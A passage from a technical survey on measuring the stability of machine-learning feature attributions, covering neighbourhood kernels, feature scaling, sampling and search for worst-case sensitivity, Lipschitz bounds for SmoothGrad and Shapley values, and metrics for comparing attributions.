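| Exact Gaussian process, unknown mean | 1.41 | −0.13 | 4.63 | 5.64 |

Ordinary Gaussian weights penalise the trend more than the zigzag, because the trend's ends are further apart. The inverse kernel penalises the trend about one-ninth as much as the zigzag.

The last row uses the corrected matrix for three points. The trend still has a lower loss, but only slightly, so most of the ninefold gap comes from leaving out the correction. Tadesse and colleagues justify leaving it out by proving that each weight approaches its exact value as the number of inputs and the variance for the mean go to infinity. However, the loss adds up $N^2$ weights, so small errors in each can still add up to a large error in the total.

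The sign of $s$ is also inconsistent. The derivation and the appendix have $s = -k^{-1}$, but the description of the image experiments has $s = k^{-1}$. With the positive sign, the zigzag would have a loss of −6.07, and larger zigzags would have even lower losses. The second formula is probably missing a minus sign.

Losses with inverse-kernel weights are hard to compare across bandwidths. At $\Lambda = 10$, the two weights in the three-point example are about 10,000 and −5,000. The loss for the trend, about 0.5, is a small difference between large numbers, so rounding errors can easily make it inaccurate.

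### Scaling the features

All these kernels depend on a distance between inputs, and for tabular data Euclidean distance depends on the units. In raw units, a 30-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars is 32 away from a 60-year-old who earns 50,010 and 1,000 away from another 30-year-old who earns 51,000. If we divide each feature by its standard deviation, say 15 years and 30,000 dollars, the distances become 2 and 0.03.

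This standardisation is common. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) estimates sensitivity from 50 random directions at a distance of exactly 0.1 in standardised feature space. With the standard deviations above, a step of that size changes age by at most 1.5 years. Near-duplicate features still count twice after standardisation, so in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) removed highly correlated features before training.

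*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), a paper on business data, instead adds Gaussian noise in proportion to each feature's magnitude. This suits prices and quantities, whose errors often grow with their size. Read literally, though, this rule makes the neighbourhood depend on where a feature's scale has its zero. Noise of 1% is 0.2 degrees for a temperature of 20 °C, but 2.9 degrees for the same temperature in kelvins. A feature with the value 0 gets no noise.

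Categories have no natural distance. Under one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own 0-or-1 column, changing one category changes two columns and moves the input by $\sqrt 2$. For standardised data, a change from married to single is then as large as a difference of 21 years in age, although nobody chose that equivalence deliberately. Setting a probability of change for each category avoids this problem. Vascotto and colleagues generate random neighbours by changing each category with a default probability of 0.05. With seven categorical features, about 70% of neighbours keep all their categories.

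*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes replacing binary features with random values that are 1 with probability 0.03. Taken literally, this would turn nearly every 1 into a 0. Their stated aim was to alter only a small fraction of samples, so they probably meant that each binary feature has a 3% chance of being flipped.

One-hot encoding also affects the comparison of attributions. The methods that Vascotto and colleagues tested give zero to every column whose value is zero, so when a category changes, the score moves to another column. If a score of 0.5 moves from "married" to "single", the measured change is 0.71. Vascotto and colleagues merge the columns into one score per original feature, which reduces this change to zero. Merging is reasonable if the reader wants to know how much marital status mattered, but it hides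 that the score now refers to a different status.

### Neighbours that resemble the data

Random noise can produce inputs unlike any in the data, where the model had nothing to learn from. Vascotto and colleagues propose neighbourhoods that stay closer to real records:

1. Group the validation data into clusters of about ten records, and represent each cluster by its medoid, the most central record.
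2. Find the cluster of the input, and pick at random one of the five medoids nearest to that cluster's own.
3. Move the numerical features a small fraction of the way towards the chosen medoid, 5% on average by default.
4. Copy each category from the medoid with a small probability, again 5% by default.
5. Repeat until there are at least 100 neighbours.

In an example with points on a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 moves points off the sheet, while medoid-based neighbours stay on it even with steps of 30%. Copying categories one at a time can still create combinations that appear in no record. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) and *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025) later recommend the same scheme, and the second applies it to frost predictions.

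Vascotto and colleagues measure stability by the average rank correlation between attributions, so a higher score means greater stability. Medoid-based neighbourhoods gave higher averages than random ones. They count this as confirmation because they had required a good estimator to behave this way. But higher scores alone don't show that the medoid neighbourhoods are more informative, since smaller perturbations would also raise the scores.

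Their other test is more informative. For each dataset they trained three networks of different sizes and checked whether a record's stability score predicts that all three agree on its class. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For explanations that combine three attribution methods, medoid neighbourhoods did better on five of the seven usable datasets, though the gap on one of these, bank marketing, was tiny (0.667 against 0.661). Random neighbourhoods did clearly better on the Adult income data (0.83 against 0.70). These results make the case for staying near the data plausible but don't settle it. The case also doesn't apply to attacks, since an attacker has no reason to stay near real records.

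### Many features

Distances between records vary less, relative to their average, in high dimensions. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With two features, 95% of pairs of records are between 0.3 and 3.8 apart, so some are much closer than others. With 784 features, 95% of pairs are between 37.6 and 41.6 apart. A Gaussian kernel with $\Lambda = 40$ gives pairs at the near end of that range only 10% more weight than pairs at the far end, so the weights are nearly uniform. With $\Lambda = 4$, pairs at the near end get 20,000 times the weight, and a few pairs determine the result. Real images have strongly correlated pixels and behave as if they had fewer dimensions, but the useful range of bandwidths can still be narrow.

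Even a large image dataset may contain no close neighbour of a given picture. Tadesse and colleagues use randomly perturbed copies of the picture instead of other pictures for the explanations they display.

The shape of the neighbourhood also matters more with many features. For a smooth attribution and a small neighbourhood, the mean squared change in the attribution depends on how far each feature moves. A uniform ball of radius $r$ is equivalent to a Gaussian kernel with $\Lambda = r/\sqrt{d+2}$, and a box in which every feature moves by up to $r$ is equivalent to one with $\Lambda = r/\sqrt 3$. With one feature, the ball and the box are identical. With 784 features and $r = 0.1$, the bandwidth is 0.0036 for the ball and 0.058 for the box, and the mean squared change is 262 times larger over the box.

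For the same reason, the rule that $R$ should be about as large as $\Lambda$ does not directly apply to high-dimensional inputs. Tadesse and colleagues recommend local points for such inputs, but they tested the rule with one feature. With 784 features, most of a Gaussian kernel's total weight lies at a distance of about $28\Lambda$, and a ball of radius $\Lambda$ contains practically none of it.

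### Distance inside the model

Two inputs can be close together and get the same prediction while the model processes them differently. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with a small network trained to separate two rings of points. They perturbed test points slightly and kept only neighbours with the same predicted class. For some of these neighbours, the values computed in the hidden layer (the internal representation) were far from those of the original point and similar to those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes. One of the three relative stability scores they propose compares the change in the explanation with the change in the representation.

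A kernel can use this distance too, with $h(x)$ for the representation:

$$s(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x) - h(x')\|^2}{2\Lambda^2}\right).$$

A kernel that weights pairs of inputs by how similarly the model processes them suits an engineer who wants to know whether an explanation method reacts to anything besides the model. It suits a patient less well, because if the model processes two nearly identical patients differently, the kernel gives the pair little weight, and a large difference between their explanations barely affects the score.

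The distance also depends on details that have no effect on predictions. In a ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But distances in the first layer become ten times as large, so the bandwidth has to be set separately for each network. The distance varies with the choice of layer too, and computing it requires access to the model's internals.

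### Keeping only neighbours with the same predicted class

Many stability scores compare $x$ only with neighbours that the model puts in the same class. Agarwal and colleagues include this condition when they write out Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio, and the DFKI catalogue also attributes it to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but the original formulas do not contain it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola only remark, when motivating the score, that the change to the input should be too subtle to alter the prediction much.

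The filter removes jumps in the explanation that are caused by a change in which class is being explained. Software often explains whichever class the model predicts, so the explained output switches at the decision boundary. For example, a two-class model might have the probabilities $p(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ and $1 - p(x)$. At $x = 0$ their gradients are 0.25 and −0.25, so a gradient explanation of the predicted class jumps by 0.5 as $x$ passes zero, although the model is smooth. Explaining the same class on both sides of the boundary also removes the jump, without discarding any neighbours.

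The filter may exclude the comparisons a user most needs. A person whose loan application narrowly failed may want to compare their explanation with that of a similar applicant who succeeded, but a filtered score never includes that pair. The filter is also coarse. If $x$ has a probability of 0.51, the filter keeps a neighbour with a probability of 0.99 but drops one with 0.49.

Vascotto and colleagues limit the loss of neighbours by tuning the size of the perturbations until at least 95% of neighbours, on average, keep the same class. This average can hide large losses near the decision boundary, because it is still 95% if one record in ten loses half its neighbours and the rest lose none. Tuning also gives each dataset a different neighbourhood. The noise in their random scheme has a standard deviation of 0.05 for the Adult data and 0.001 for a set of ocean measurements, so the scores measure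 stability at very different scales.

### A procedure

The choice of kernel and neighbourhood depends on the purpose of the measurement. If the inputs contain measurement error, a Gaussian kernel can represent it directly, with a separate bandwidth for each feature equal to that feature's typical error. A study of attacks should include every input within the attacker's reach, even unrealistic ones, and use a maximum instead of an average. A test of whether similar people get similar explanations should compare real records, using a distance that reflects what the users would call similar. Tadesse and colleagues also recommend basing the choice on domain knowledge.

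The report should then give enough detail for someone else to rebuild the neighbourhood: the kernel and its bandwidth or radius, the scaling of the features, the treatment of categories, and whether the score is divided by the total weight. If there is a class filter, the report should also state how many neighbours it removed and preferably give the score without it. Even a small ambiguity can change the neighbourhood. For example, Agarwal and colleagues write their noise as $\mathcal N(x, 0.05)$, which could mean a standard deviation of 0.05 or a variance of 0.05. A variance of 0.05 would make the standard deviation more than four times as large.

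Finally, the ranking of two explanations may depend on the bandwidth, so it is best to measure at several bandwidths. The table gives $A_s$ for two gradients from earlier sections, with neighbours drawn from the whole number line.

| Bandwidth $\Lambda$ | Gradient of $x^3$ at 1 | Gradient of $\max(0, x)$ at −0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0036 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.496 |
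| 0.2 | 1.48 | 0.498 |
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 0.499 |

The cubic's gradient is steadier at bandwidths up to 0.1, and the ReLU gradient is steadier at 0.2 and above. If the input comes from a sensor with a typical error of 0.05, only the upper part of the table is relevant. If nobody knows the error to within a factor of ten, the table can't establish which explanation is steadier.

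## Estimating the scores with a limited budget

Each neighbour requires another run of the explanation method. Yeh and colleagues compared each image with 50 random neighbours, and each of their SmoothGrad attributions averaged 200 gradients. Measuring max-sensitivity for one image therefore took 51 × 200 = 10,200 gradient computations, including those for the image itself.

### Sampling an average and sampling a maximum

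To estimate average sensitivity, one draws $n$ neighbours from the chosen distribution, explains each of them and takes the mean of the changes. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions its average equals the true score whatever $n$ is, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The same works for similarity-weighted averages if the probability of drawing a neighbour is proportional to its weight. (Taking a square root afterwards, as in a root-mean-square ratio, makes the result slightly too low on average.)

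A sampled maximum, however, is too low on average. The largest change among $n$ sampled neighbours can't exceed the largest change in the whole neighbourhood, and equals it only if the sample includes a worst neighbour.

Suppose that the attribution changes by 1 in 1% of the neighbourhood and not at all elsewhere. Twenty random neighbours all fall outside that 1% with probability $0.99^{20} = 0.82$, so the estimated max-sensitivity is 0 instead of 1 in 82% of runs. It takes 299 samples to bring this probability below 5%. The average sensitivity is 0.01, and its estimate from the same 20 samples is also 0 in 82% of runs and at least 0.05 in the rest. The estimate is correct on average, but no single run gives 0.01, so an unbiased estimate from few samples still needs a standard error.

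For any deterministic explanation method, we can say with 95% confidence that the largest of 50 sampled changes is at least as large as the change at 94% of the neighbourhood. For ten samples, the number Martino and Tschiatschek used, the figure is 74%, so a value from ten samples is better described as a high quantile of the change than as its maximum.

With many features, more samples may barely help. The worst case is a rank-one Jacobian, where the attribution changes along only one direction. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 entries, a random direction is usually nearly orthogonal to that one. The table gives the probability of missing the 1% region in the previous example, and the median share of the true Lipschitz score that random directions reach for a rank-one Jacobian at small radius.

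| Random neighbours | Probability of missing a 1% region | Share of the Lipschitz score reached, rank-one Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 1.3% |

A thousand samples almost solve the first problem, but even a million barely reduce the second. The severity of the second problem depends on the stable rank of the Jacobian, $\|J\|_F^2 / \|J\|^2$, which is 1 for a rank-one matrix and $d$ for a matrix that stretches all directions equally. At small radius, the root-mean-square ratio over random directions is $\sqrt{\text{stable rank}/d}$ times the Lipschitz score, so a stable rank of 100 would still give only 2.6% of the score for this image. Two methods with the same true score can therefore get very different estimates if their Jacobians have different stable ranks.

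Libraries such as Quantus and Captum provide explanation metrics as ready-made functions. Anyone who uses one should look up the number of samples, the radius and the norm in the installed version and report all three. The number of samples alone can change a result considerably. If a large change occupies 5% of the neighbourhood, ten samples miss it 60% of the time and 50 samples miss it 8% of the time.

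### Searching for the worst neighbour

A search uses the results so far to decide where to look next. Gradient explanations of smooth models allow a very cheap one, because their Jacobian is the Hessian of the model and therefore symmetric:

1. Take a short step from $x$ in a random direction and record the change in the attribution.
2. Rescale that change to the length of the step and use it as the next step from $x$.
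3. Repeat until the ratio of attribution change to step length stops growing.

This is power iteration, a standard way to find the largest absolute eigenvalue of a matrix. For the earlier model $14x_1^2$ with 784 features, the first random step gives a ratio of about 1. The attribution changes only in its first entry, so the second step goes along $x_1$. Two extra explanations are therefore enough to find the true score, 28, which a million random ones could not find. Most Jacobians need more steps, and a Jacobian that isn't symmetric also requires products with its transpose. Automatic differentiation can compute these products if the explanation method is differentiable.

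Power iteration finds the score only in the limit of a small radius. For a larger neighbourhood, gradient ascent can search for the neighbour that maximises the change in the attribution. Each step moves the neighbour along the gradient of this change and pulls it back if it leaves the neighbourhood. The search has to start at a random neighbour, because the squared change has zero slope at $x$, and it needs several starts because it can settle on a local peak. For gradient explanations of a ReLU network, the search often has no slope to follow, because the Hessian is zero almost everywhere. One remedy is to search on a copy of the network with softplus units and then evaluate the resulting neighbours on the original.

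Most explanation methods are not differentiable end to end, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ruled out gradient ascent and chose Bayesian optimisation. This method computes explanations for a few neighbours, fits a statistical model (usually a Gaussian process) to the resulting ratios, and picks the next neighbour where the fitted model predicts a high ratio or its prediction is very uncertain. It then refits the model and repeats until the budget runs out. The estimate is the largest ratio it has measured.

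Bayesian optimisation works best with a few features and a ratio that varies smoothly. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so 200 explanations are too few to vary each pixel even once. The method also fits a model in which neighbours close to each other have similar ratios, so it can easily miss a narrow region where the attribution jumps.

The maximum over data points needs no search. For the roughly 600 people in the COMPAS test set, it takes 600 explanations and about 180,000 distances, which a computer calculates almost instantly. The result is exact for that sample but depends on its size, so scores of this kind from datasets of different sizes are not comparable. For example, the gradient of the ReLU function $\max(0, x)$ jumps at zero, so the largest ratio comes from the two records on either side of zero. If 100 records are spread between −1 and 1, neighbouring records are 0.02 apart on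 average. With 10,000 records they are 0.0002 apart, and the largest ratio is about 100 times higher.

If the explanation method is deterministic, none of these searches can overshoot the true maximum. One can run several and keep the highest result.

### Separating the input's effect from the explainer's randomness

If a method makes fresh random draws for every explanation, a sampled maximum can be too high as well as too low. The table gives an example using SmoothGrad on the cubic $x^3$ at $x = 1$, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 100 draws per explanation. It compares the true ratio of attribution change to distance with the standard deviation of the error that the draws add to that ratio.

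| Distance to the neighbour | True ratio | Error with fresh draws | Error with shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 6.03 | 8.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 6.003 | 85 | 0.06 |

The fresh draws change the attribution by about 0.09 at any distance, so the error in the ratio grows as the neighbour gets closer. With ten comparisons at a distance of 0.01, the largest measured ratio would typically be about 19, three times the true one. Max-sensitivity does not divide by distance, so the same noise adds a roughly constant amount to it.

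With shared draws, both explanations use the same 100 noise vectors, so most of the error cancels. This requires resetting the random seed before every explanation. Setting it once at the start of the program is not enough, because the second explanation would use the next numbers in the sequence.

Fixing the random seed can make the Lipschitz score unbounded for models with kinks. For example, the gradient of $|x|$ is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. With 100 fixed noise values, the SmoothGrad attribution rises from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.02, one for each noise value, and the Lipschitz score is unbounded near each step. With unlimited draws, the attribution rises smoothly. For such models, shared draws are therefore better suited to max-sensitivity or an average than to a Lipschitz score.

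Fixing the seed also removes variation that the reader of an explanation may see. Someone who runs LIME on two similar patients will normally get fresh random samples for each, so the explanations reflect differences in the sampling as well as in the input. A score for this reader should include that randomness and come with a baseline that measures it. The simplest baseline comes from explaining the same input repeatedly.

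For squared differences, one can subtract the baseline. If the errors of two explanations are independent and average to zero, the expected squared change is the true squared change plus the two error variances. In the SmoothGrad example at a distance of 0.01, the mean squared change is 0.0109, and the baseline, the mean squared difference between two runs at the same input, is 0.0072. Subtracting leaves 0.0037, whose square root, 0.061, is close to the true change of 0.060. Subtraction doesn't work for a maximum, but one can repeat the whole procedure with every neighbour replaced by $x$ itself, keeping the original distances in the denominators, and report both results.

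In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) show how much apparent instability this noise can cause. They drew ten neighbours of each test input, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature, and recorded the largest change in the attributions from SmoothGrad and from a variant of LIME. As the number of samples per explanation grew, the average of these maxima fell towards zero on all three datasets. The neighbours were no closer to the inputs, so the part that disappeared was sampling noise. The average levelled off at about 200 samples for SmoothGrad and took longer for the LIME variant.

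Few papers report a baseline of this kind. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) included one in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, as part of a test that randomises a model's weights. They explained the unchanged model twice and compared the two sets of attributions to show how much sampling alone reduces their similarity. For the largest images, they raised the number of random feature sets per explanation from 20,000 to 50,000 to get steadier Shapley values.

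### A bound for smoothed explanations

A search can underestimate the true maximum but not exceed it. A correct theoretical bound is always at least as large as the maximum and requires no search, but deriving it requires knowing some property of the model, such as a limit on its slope.

Agarwal and colleagues studied C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features. It draws Gaussian noise around $x$, queries the model at the noisy inputs and fits an ordinary linear regression, with no distance weights or limit on the number of non-zero coefficients. They prove that C-LIME and SmoothGrad return the same attribution with unlimited samples. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, the score of feature $i$ is the covariance between that feature and the model's output, divided by $\sigma^2$. For the cubic, C-LIME therefore returns the same $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$ as SmoothGrad.

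They then bound the rate at which this attribution can change. If the model's gradient never exceeds a length $G$, their theorem puts the Lipschitz constant at $G/(2\sigma)$. That is too small. For $|x|$, with $G = 1$, the SmoothGrad attribution rises at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ at zero. The error comes from a step in the proof that equates the total variation distance between two distributions with the integral of the absolute difference of their densities, when it is half that integral. A direct calculation gives the right constant for any number of features:

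$$\|E(x) - E(x')\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{G}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\| .$$

The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable. The function $|x|$ attains the bound, so a tighter bound would require more assumptions about the model.

This bound is tight enough to use, since it limits the change in the attribution to 8% of $G$ within a distance of $0.1\sigma$. It is less informative when $G$ is much larger than the gradients near $x$, as for a model with a single steep region far from $x$. If the model's output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, Wang and colleagues' bound of $2F/\sigma^2$ is smaller when $\sigma$ exceeds about $2.5F/G$. For example, the steep curve $1/(1 + e^{-1000x})$ has $G = 250$ and $F = 1$, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the gradient bound is about 2,000 and theirs is 200.

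Both bounds apply to the attribution after unlimited sampling. An average of $n$ gradients has a root-mean-square error of up to $G/\sqrt n$. With $G = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and 100 fresh draws for each explanation, two attributions can differ by 0.14 because of sampling alone, while the bound limits the real change to 0.08 for inputs 0.01 apart. Agarwal and colleagues also derive how many samples each method needs to get close to its limit, but their formulas contain an unspecified constant, so a user can't work out from them whether 100 samples are enough.

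The bound doesn't extend to LIME as people usually run it. The default implementation for tabular data first sorts each feature's values into bins. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that two inputs on either side of a bin's edge can then receive completely different explanations, however close they are.

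Yeh and colleagues prove a related result for attributions other than the gradient. Averaging an attribution over a kernel around $x$ gives a max-sensitivity no higher than the original attribution's max-sensitivity averaged over the same kernel. For the gradient of $\max(0, x)$, averaged over a distance of 1 on both sides of zero, the upper bound at a radius of 0.1 is 0.1, and the actual max-sensitivity is 0.05. Computing this bound requires estimating the original max-sensitivity at many points, so it saves no computation.

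### Bounds for attributions that remove features

SHAP and occlusion compare the model's output with and without certain features, and Lin and colleagues give one bound for a whole family of such methods. They assume that the model's output is Lipschitz everywhere with constant $L$, which excludes random forests and other models that jump. If the method replaces removed features with a fixed baseline, or with values drawn from the data regardless of the other features, then

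$$\|E(x) - E(x')\| \le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for exact Shapley values and for occlusion. The argument is short. Each score is an average of differences between two outputs, each output can change by at most $L\|x - x'\|$, and combining $d$ scores into a Euclidean length contributes the factor $\sqrt d$. For RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep the feature, there is one output instead of a difference and the factor 2 disappears.

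The bound is much looser than the one for SmoothGrad. For a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and baseline 0, the Shapley scores are $\beta_i x_i$, and their true Lipschitz constant is the largest $|\beta_i|$. The bound is $2\sqrt d$ times the length of the weight vector. With 784 features, the bound is at least 56 times the true constant, and 1,568 times if all the weights are equal.

If the model's output is a probability, every Shapley score lies between −1 and 1, so two attribution vectors can never be more than $2\sqrt d$ apart. The theorem gives a tighter limit only if $L$ times the distance between the inputs is below 1. A logistic regression can meet this condition. Its constant $L$ is a quarter of the length of its coefficient vector, so the coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1 that Lin and colleagues used in a synthetic test give $L = 1.48$. At a distance of 0.1, the theorem then limits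 the change in the vector of four Shapley scores to 0.59, compared with the trivial limit of 4.

The exact $L$ is hard to compute for a deep network. Multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices gives an estimate, but it can be far above the true constant, and the bound then fails the test even at small distances. Grouping features lowers the other factor, $2\sqrt d$. Using 4 × 4 patches of an MNIST digit as features reduces their number from 784 to 49, which lowers $2\sqrt d$ from 56 to 14.

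Some implementations of SHAP draw the missing features from their distribution given the remaining features, which keeps the altered inputs realistic. The constant $L$ in the bound then becomes $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest absolute output and $M$ limits how fast that distribution can change with the remaining features. In the synthetic test, the correlation between two of the four features could be varied. At a correlation of 0.99, the Lipschitz bound for the Shapley scores rises from 5.9 to about 46. At a correlation of 1 it is infinite, although the measured changes stayed moderate. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative and suggest tightening them with local versions.

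The bound does give a reason to control the model's slope. Networks they trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had steadier Shapley values under random perturbations on wine-quality data and MNIST. The guarantees of Jin and colleagues (2025), which don't limit how the attribution changes, can't fill the gap for deep networks.

### The share of nearby pairs that satisfy a bound

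Instead of bounding the worst case, one can ask how often the explanations of nearby inputs are similar enough. Khan and colleagues define the astuteness of an explanation method as

$$A_{r,\lambda} = \Pr\big(\|E(x) - E(x')\| \le \lambda\|x - x'\| \;\big|\; \|x - x'\| \le r\big),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the data. A value of 1 means that practically every pair within $r$ satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant $\lambda$.

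For the gradient of the cubic, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2, the ratio of a close pair is about six times their midpoint. At $\lambda = 9$, pairs with midpoints below 1.5 pass, so astuteness is about 0.75. The gradient of $\max(0, x)$, with inputs between −1 and 1 and $r = 0.1$, has an astuteness of about 0.97 at any positive $\lambda$ below 10, because only pairs on opposite sides of the kink fail. Astuteness depends only on the fraction of pairs that fail, not on how far their ratios exceed $\lambda$, so it stays high even though the average Lipschitz score over the same inputs is infinite.

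Astuteness is a probability, so if the explanations are deterministic, the share of passing pairs in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of it. A hundred records need only 100 explanations and provide 4,950 pairs, though only pairs within distance $r$ count. Because the pairs share records, they are not independent, and the standard error should come from resampling records. When Khan and colleagues estimated the quantity in their theory, they set $r$ to the median distance between training points. That treats half of all pairs as nearby, so the estimate is not very local.

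Their theory links astuteness to the same kind of probability for the model. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for at least a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of input pairs within distance $r$ of each other, the outputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. For SHAP, they show that astuteness at $\lambda = 2\sqrt d\,L$ is at least $1 - \beta$, where $\beta$ is at least $\alpha$ and approaches it under an assumption about masked inputs. SHAP evaluates the model on inputs with some features set to zero, and good behaviour on real data is weak evidence of good behaviour on those inputs. For RISE, their proof covers only models that satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair.

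For methods that remove one feature at a time, the theorem states the bound with $\alpha$ itself and no further assumption. But these methods also evaluate masked inputs, so the theorem needs the assumption about masked inputs here too. Suppose that both features of every record lie between 1 and 2, and that the model returns 0 there but $\sin(1000x_2)$ when $x_1$ is 0. The model is constant on the data, so $\alpha = 0$ for any $L$. Yet the score of the first feature is $-\sin(1000x_2)$, which varies between −1 and 1 over tiny distances.

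Khan and colleagues compared the predicted lower limit with the measured astuteness for 84 combinations of dataset, model and explanation method, averaging the difference over a range of $\lambda$. The average gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.003 to 0.761 and exceeded 0.3 in more than half of the combinations. For large inputs, the factor $2\sqrt d$ alone accounts for much of the gap. For an MNIST digit, for example, a model with $L = 0.1$ has a guarantee only when $\lambda$ is at least 5.6.

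Measuring astuteness directly is therefore better whenever computing a hundred or so explanations is feasible. The bound requires only the model's predictions, so it is worth computing when a single explanation takes minutes, provided that the pairs used to compute it include masked inputs.

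## Comparing explanation methods on a common scale

Suppose two teams explain the same classifier with the same method, but one expresses the predicted probability as a fraction and the other as a percentage. The second team's attributions are 100 times as large, although the two sets of explanations are equally stable. The second team's local Lipschitz score, max-sensitivity and average sensitivity are also 100 times as large, and its similarity-weighted loss is 10,000 times as large because it squares the differences.

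Changing an input's unit can even reverse the ranking of two methods. For the cubic at $x = 1$ with $r = 0.1$, converting the input from metres to centimetres lowers the gradient's Lipschitz score from 6.3 to 0.00063 but Integrated Gradients' score only from 3.31 to 0.0331, so the gradient now looks steadier. Agarwal and colleagues write that the Lipschitz ratio should ideally be close to 1, but this target depends on the units, since expressing attributions as percentages instead of fractions turns a ratio of 1 into 100.

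Stability scores also depend on which output one explains. Many classifiers compute a score called a logit and convert it to a probability $p$. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit. At $p = 0.99$ this factor is about 0.01, so explanations of confident predictions look far more stable if one explains the probability instead of the logit.

### Comparing directions, ranks and top features

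The simplest remedy is to scale every attribution to length 1 before comparing, as Yeh and colleagues did. Other comparisons discard more of the attribution. The table shows the results of five of them on four invented pairs.

| Attribution at $x$ | Attribution at $x'$ | Euclidean distance | Distance at length 1 | Cosine distance | Spearman correlation | Same top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
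| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (5.0, 3.0, 2.0) | 5.55 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | no |
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 1 | yes |
| (0.002, 0.001, 0) | (0.001, 0.002, 0) | 0.0014 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.5 | no |

Scaling removes the factor of 10 in the first row, whether it comes from a change of unit or from a real change in the explanation. It can also magnify differences between tiny attributions, like the two in the last row. Attributions are often this small where a classifier's output has levelled off, and a reader would probably ignore them. After scaling, these two are 0.63 apart, about thirty times as far apart as the second pair.

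Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two attributions. It equals half the squared Euclidean distance between them after both are scaled to length 1, so for a single pair it adds no information beyond that distance. However, the squaring affects ratios. A 10-degree turn has a cosine distance of 0.015 and a 20-degree turn has 0.060, four times as much. If an attribution turns steadily as the input moves, cosine distance divided by input distance therefore shrinks towards zero for the closest neighbours, and the attribution looks stable however fast it turns. The angle is a better numerator for a Lipschitz ratio.

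Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank. It is 1 when two attributions put the features in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. In the third row, the correlation is 1 even though the top feature's share of the total falls from 90% to 40%. With many features, the unimportant ones dominate the result. If ten of 100 features keep their ranks and the other 90 have scores near zero that change places at random, the correlation averages 0.27. The result also depends on whether one ranks signed scores or absolute values. With absolute values, a symptom that changes from strong evidence for a diagnosis to equally strong evidence against it keeps its rank.

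Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two attributions have in common. It suits readers who see only a short list, though it ignores changes of order within the list. The second pair in the table has an overlap of 0 at $k = 1$ and 1 at $k = 2$. By chance alone, two unrelated attributions for a 784-pixel image share an average of 13% of their top 100 pixels.

On images, top-$k$ overlap penalises small shifts heavily. If an explanation highlights a vertical stroke one pixel wide, and the explanation of a neighbouring input highlights the adjacent column instead, few viewers would notice, but the overlap is 0. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that such penalties make even random noise look like a strong attack on explanations. Their locality-sensitive versions count a top pixel as matched if the other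 attribution has a top pixel nearby. If $T_k(x)$ is the set of top $k$ pixels at $x$, and $N_w$ widens a set to include every pixel within $w$ rows and columns of it, the overlap becomes

$$\frac{|T_k(x) \cap N_w(T_k(x'))|}{k} .$$

Widening the other set instead gives a second score, and the two scores serve as precision and recall. With $w = 1$, the shifted stroke scores 1.

This answers the objection about shifts, but a wider window also makes agreement by chance more likely. If the top 100 pixels of two unrelated 28 × 28 attributions are scattered at random, the overlap averages about 0.7 with $w = 1$. A value of 0.7 is therefore evidence of stability only if unrelated attributions score much lower. The idea also doesn't apply to most tables, where adjacent columns have no special relation.

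### Proportional change

Agarwal and colleagues keep the size of each change but express it as a proportion. They define three scores, in which $h(x)$ is the model's internal representation and $z(x)$ its output in logits:

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x - x'}{x}\right\|, \varepsilon\right)}, \qquad \mathrm{RRS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\frac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{h(x) - h(x')}{h(x)}\right\|, \varepsilon\right)},$$

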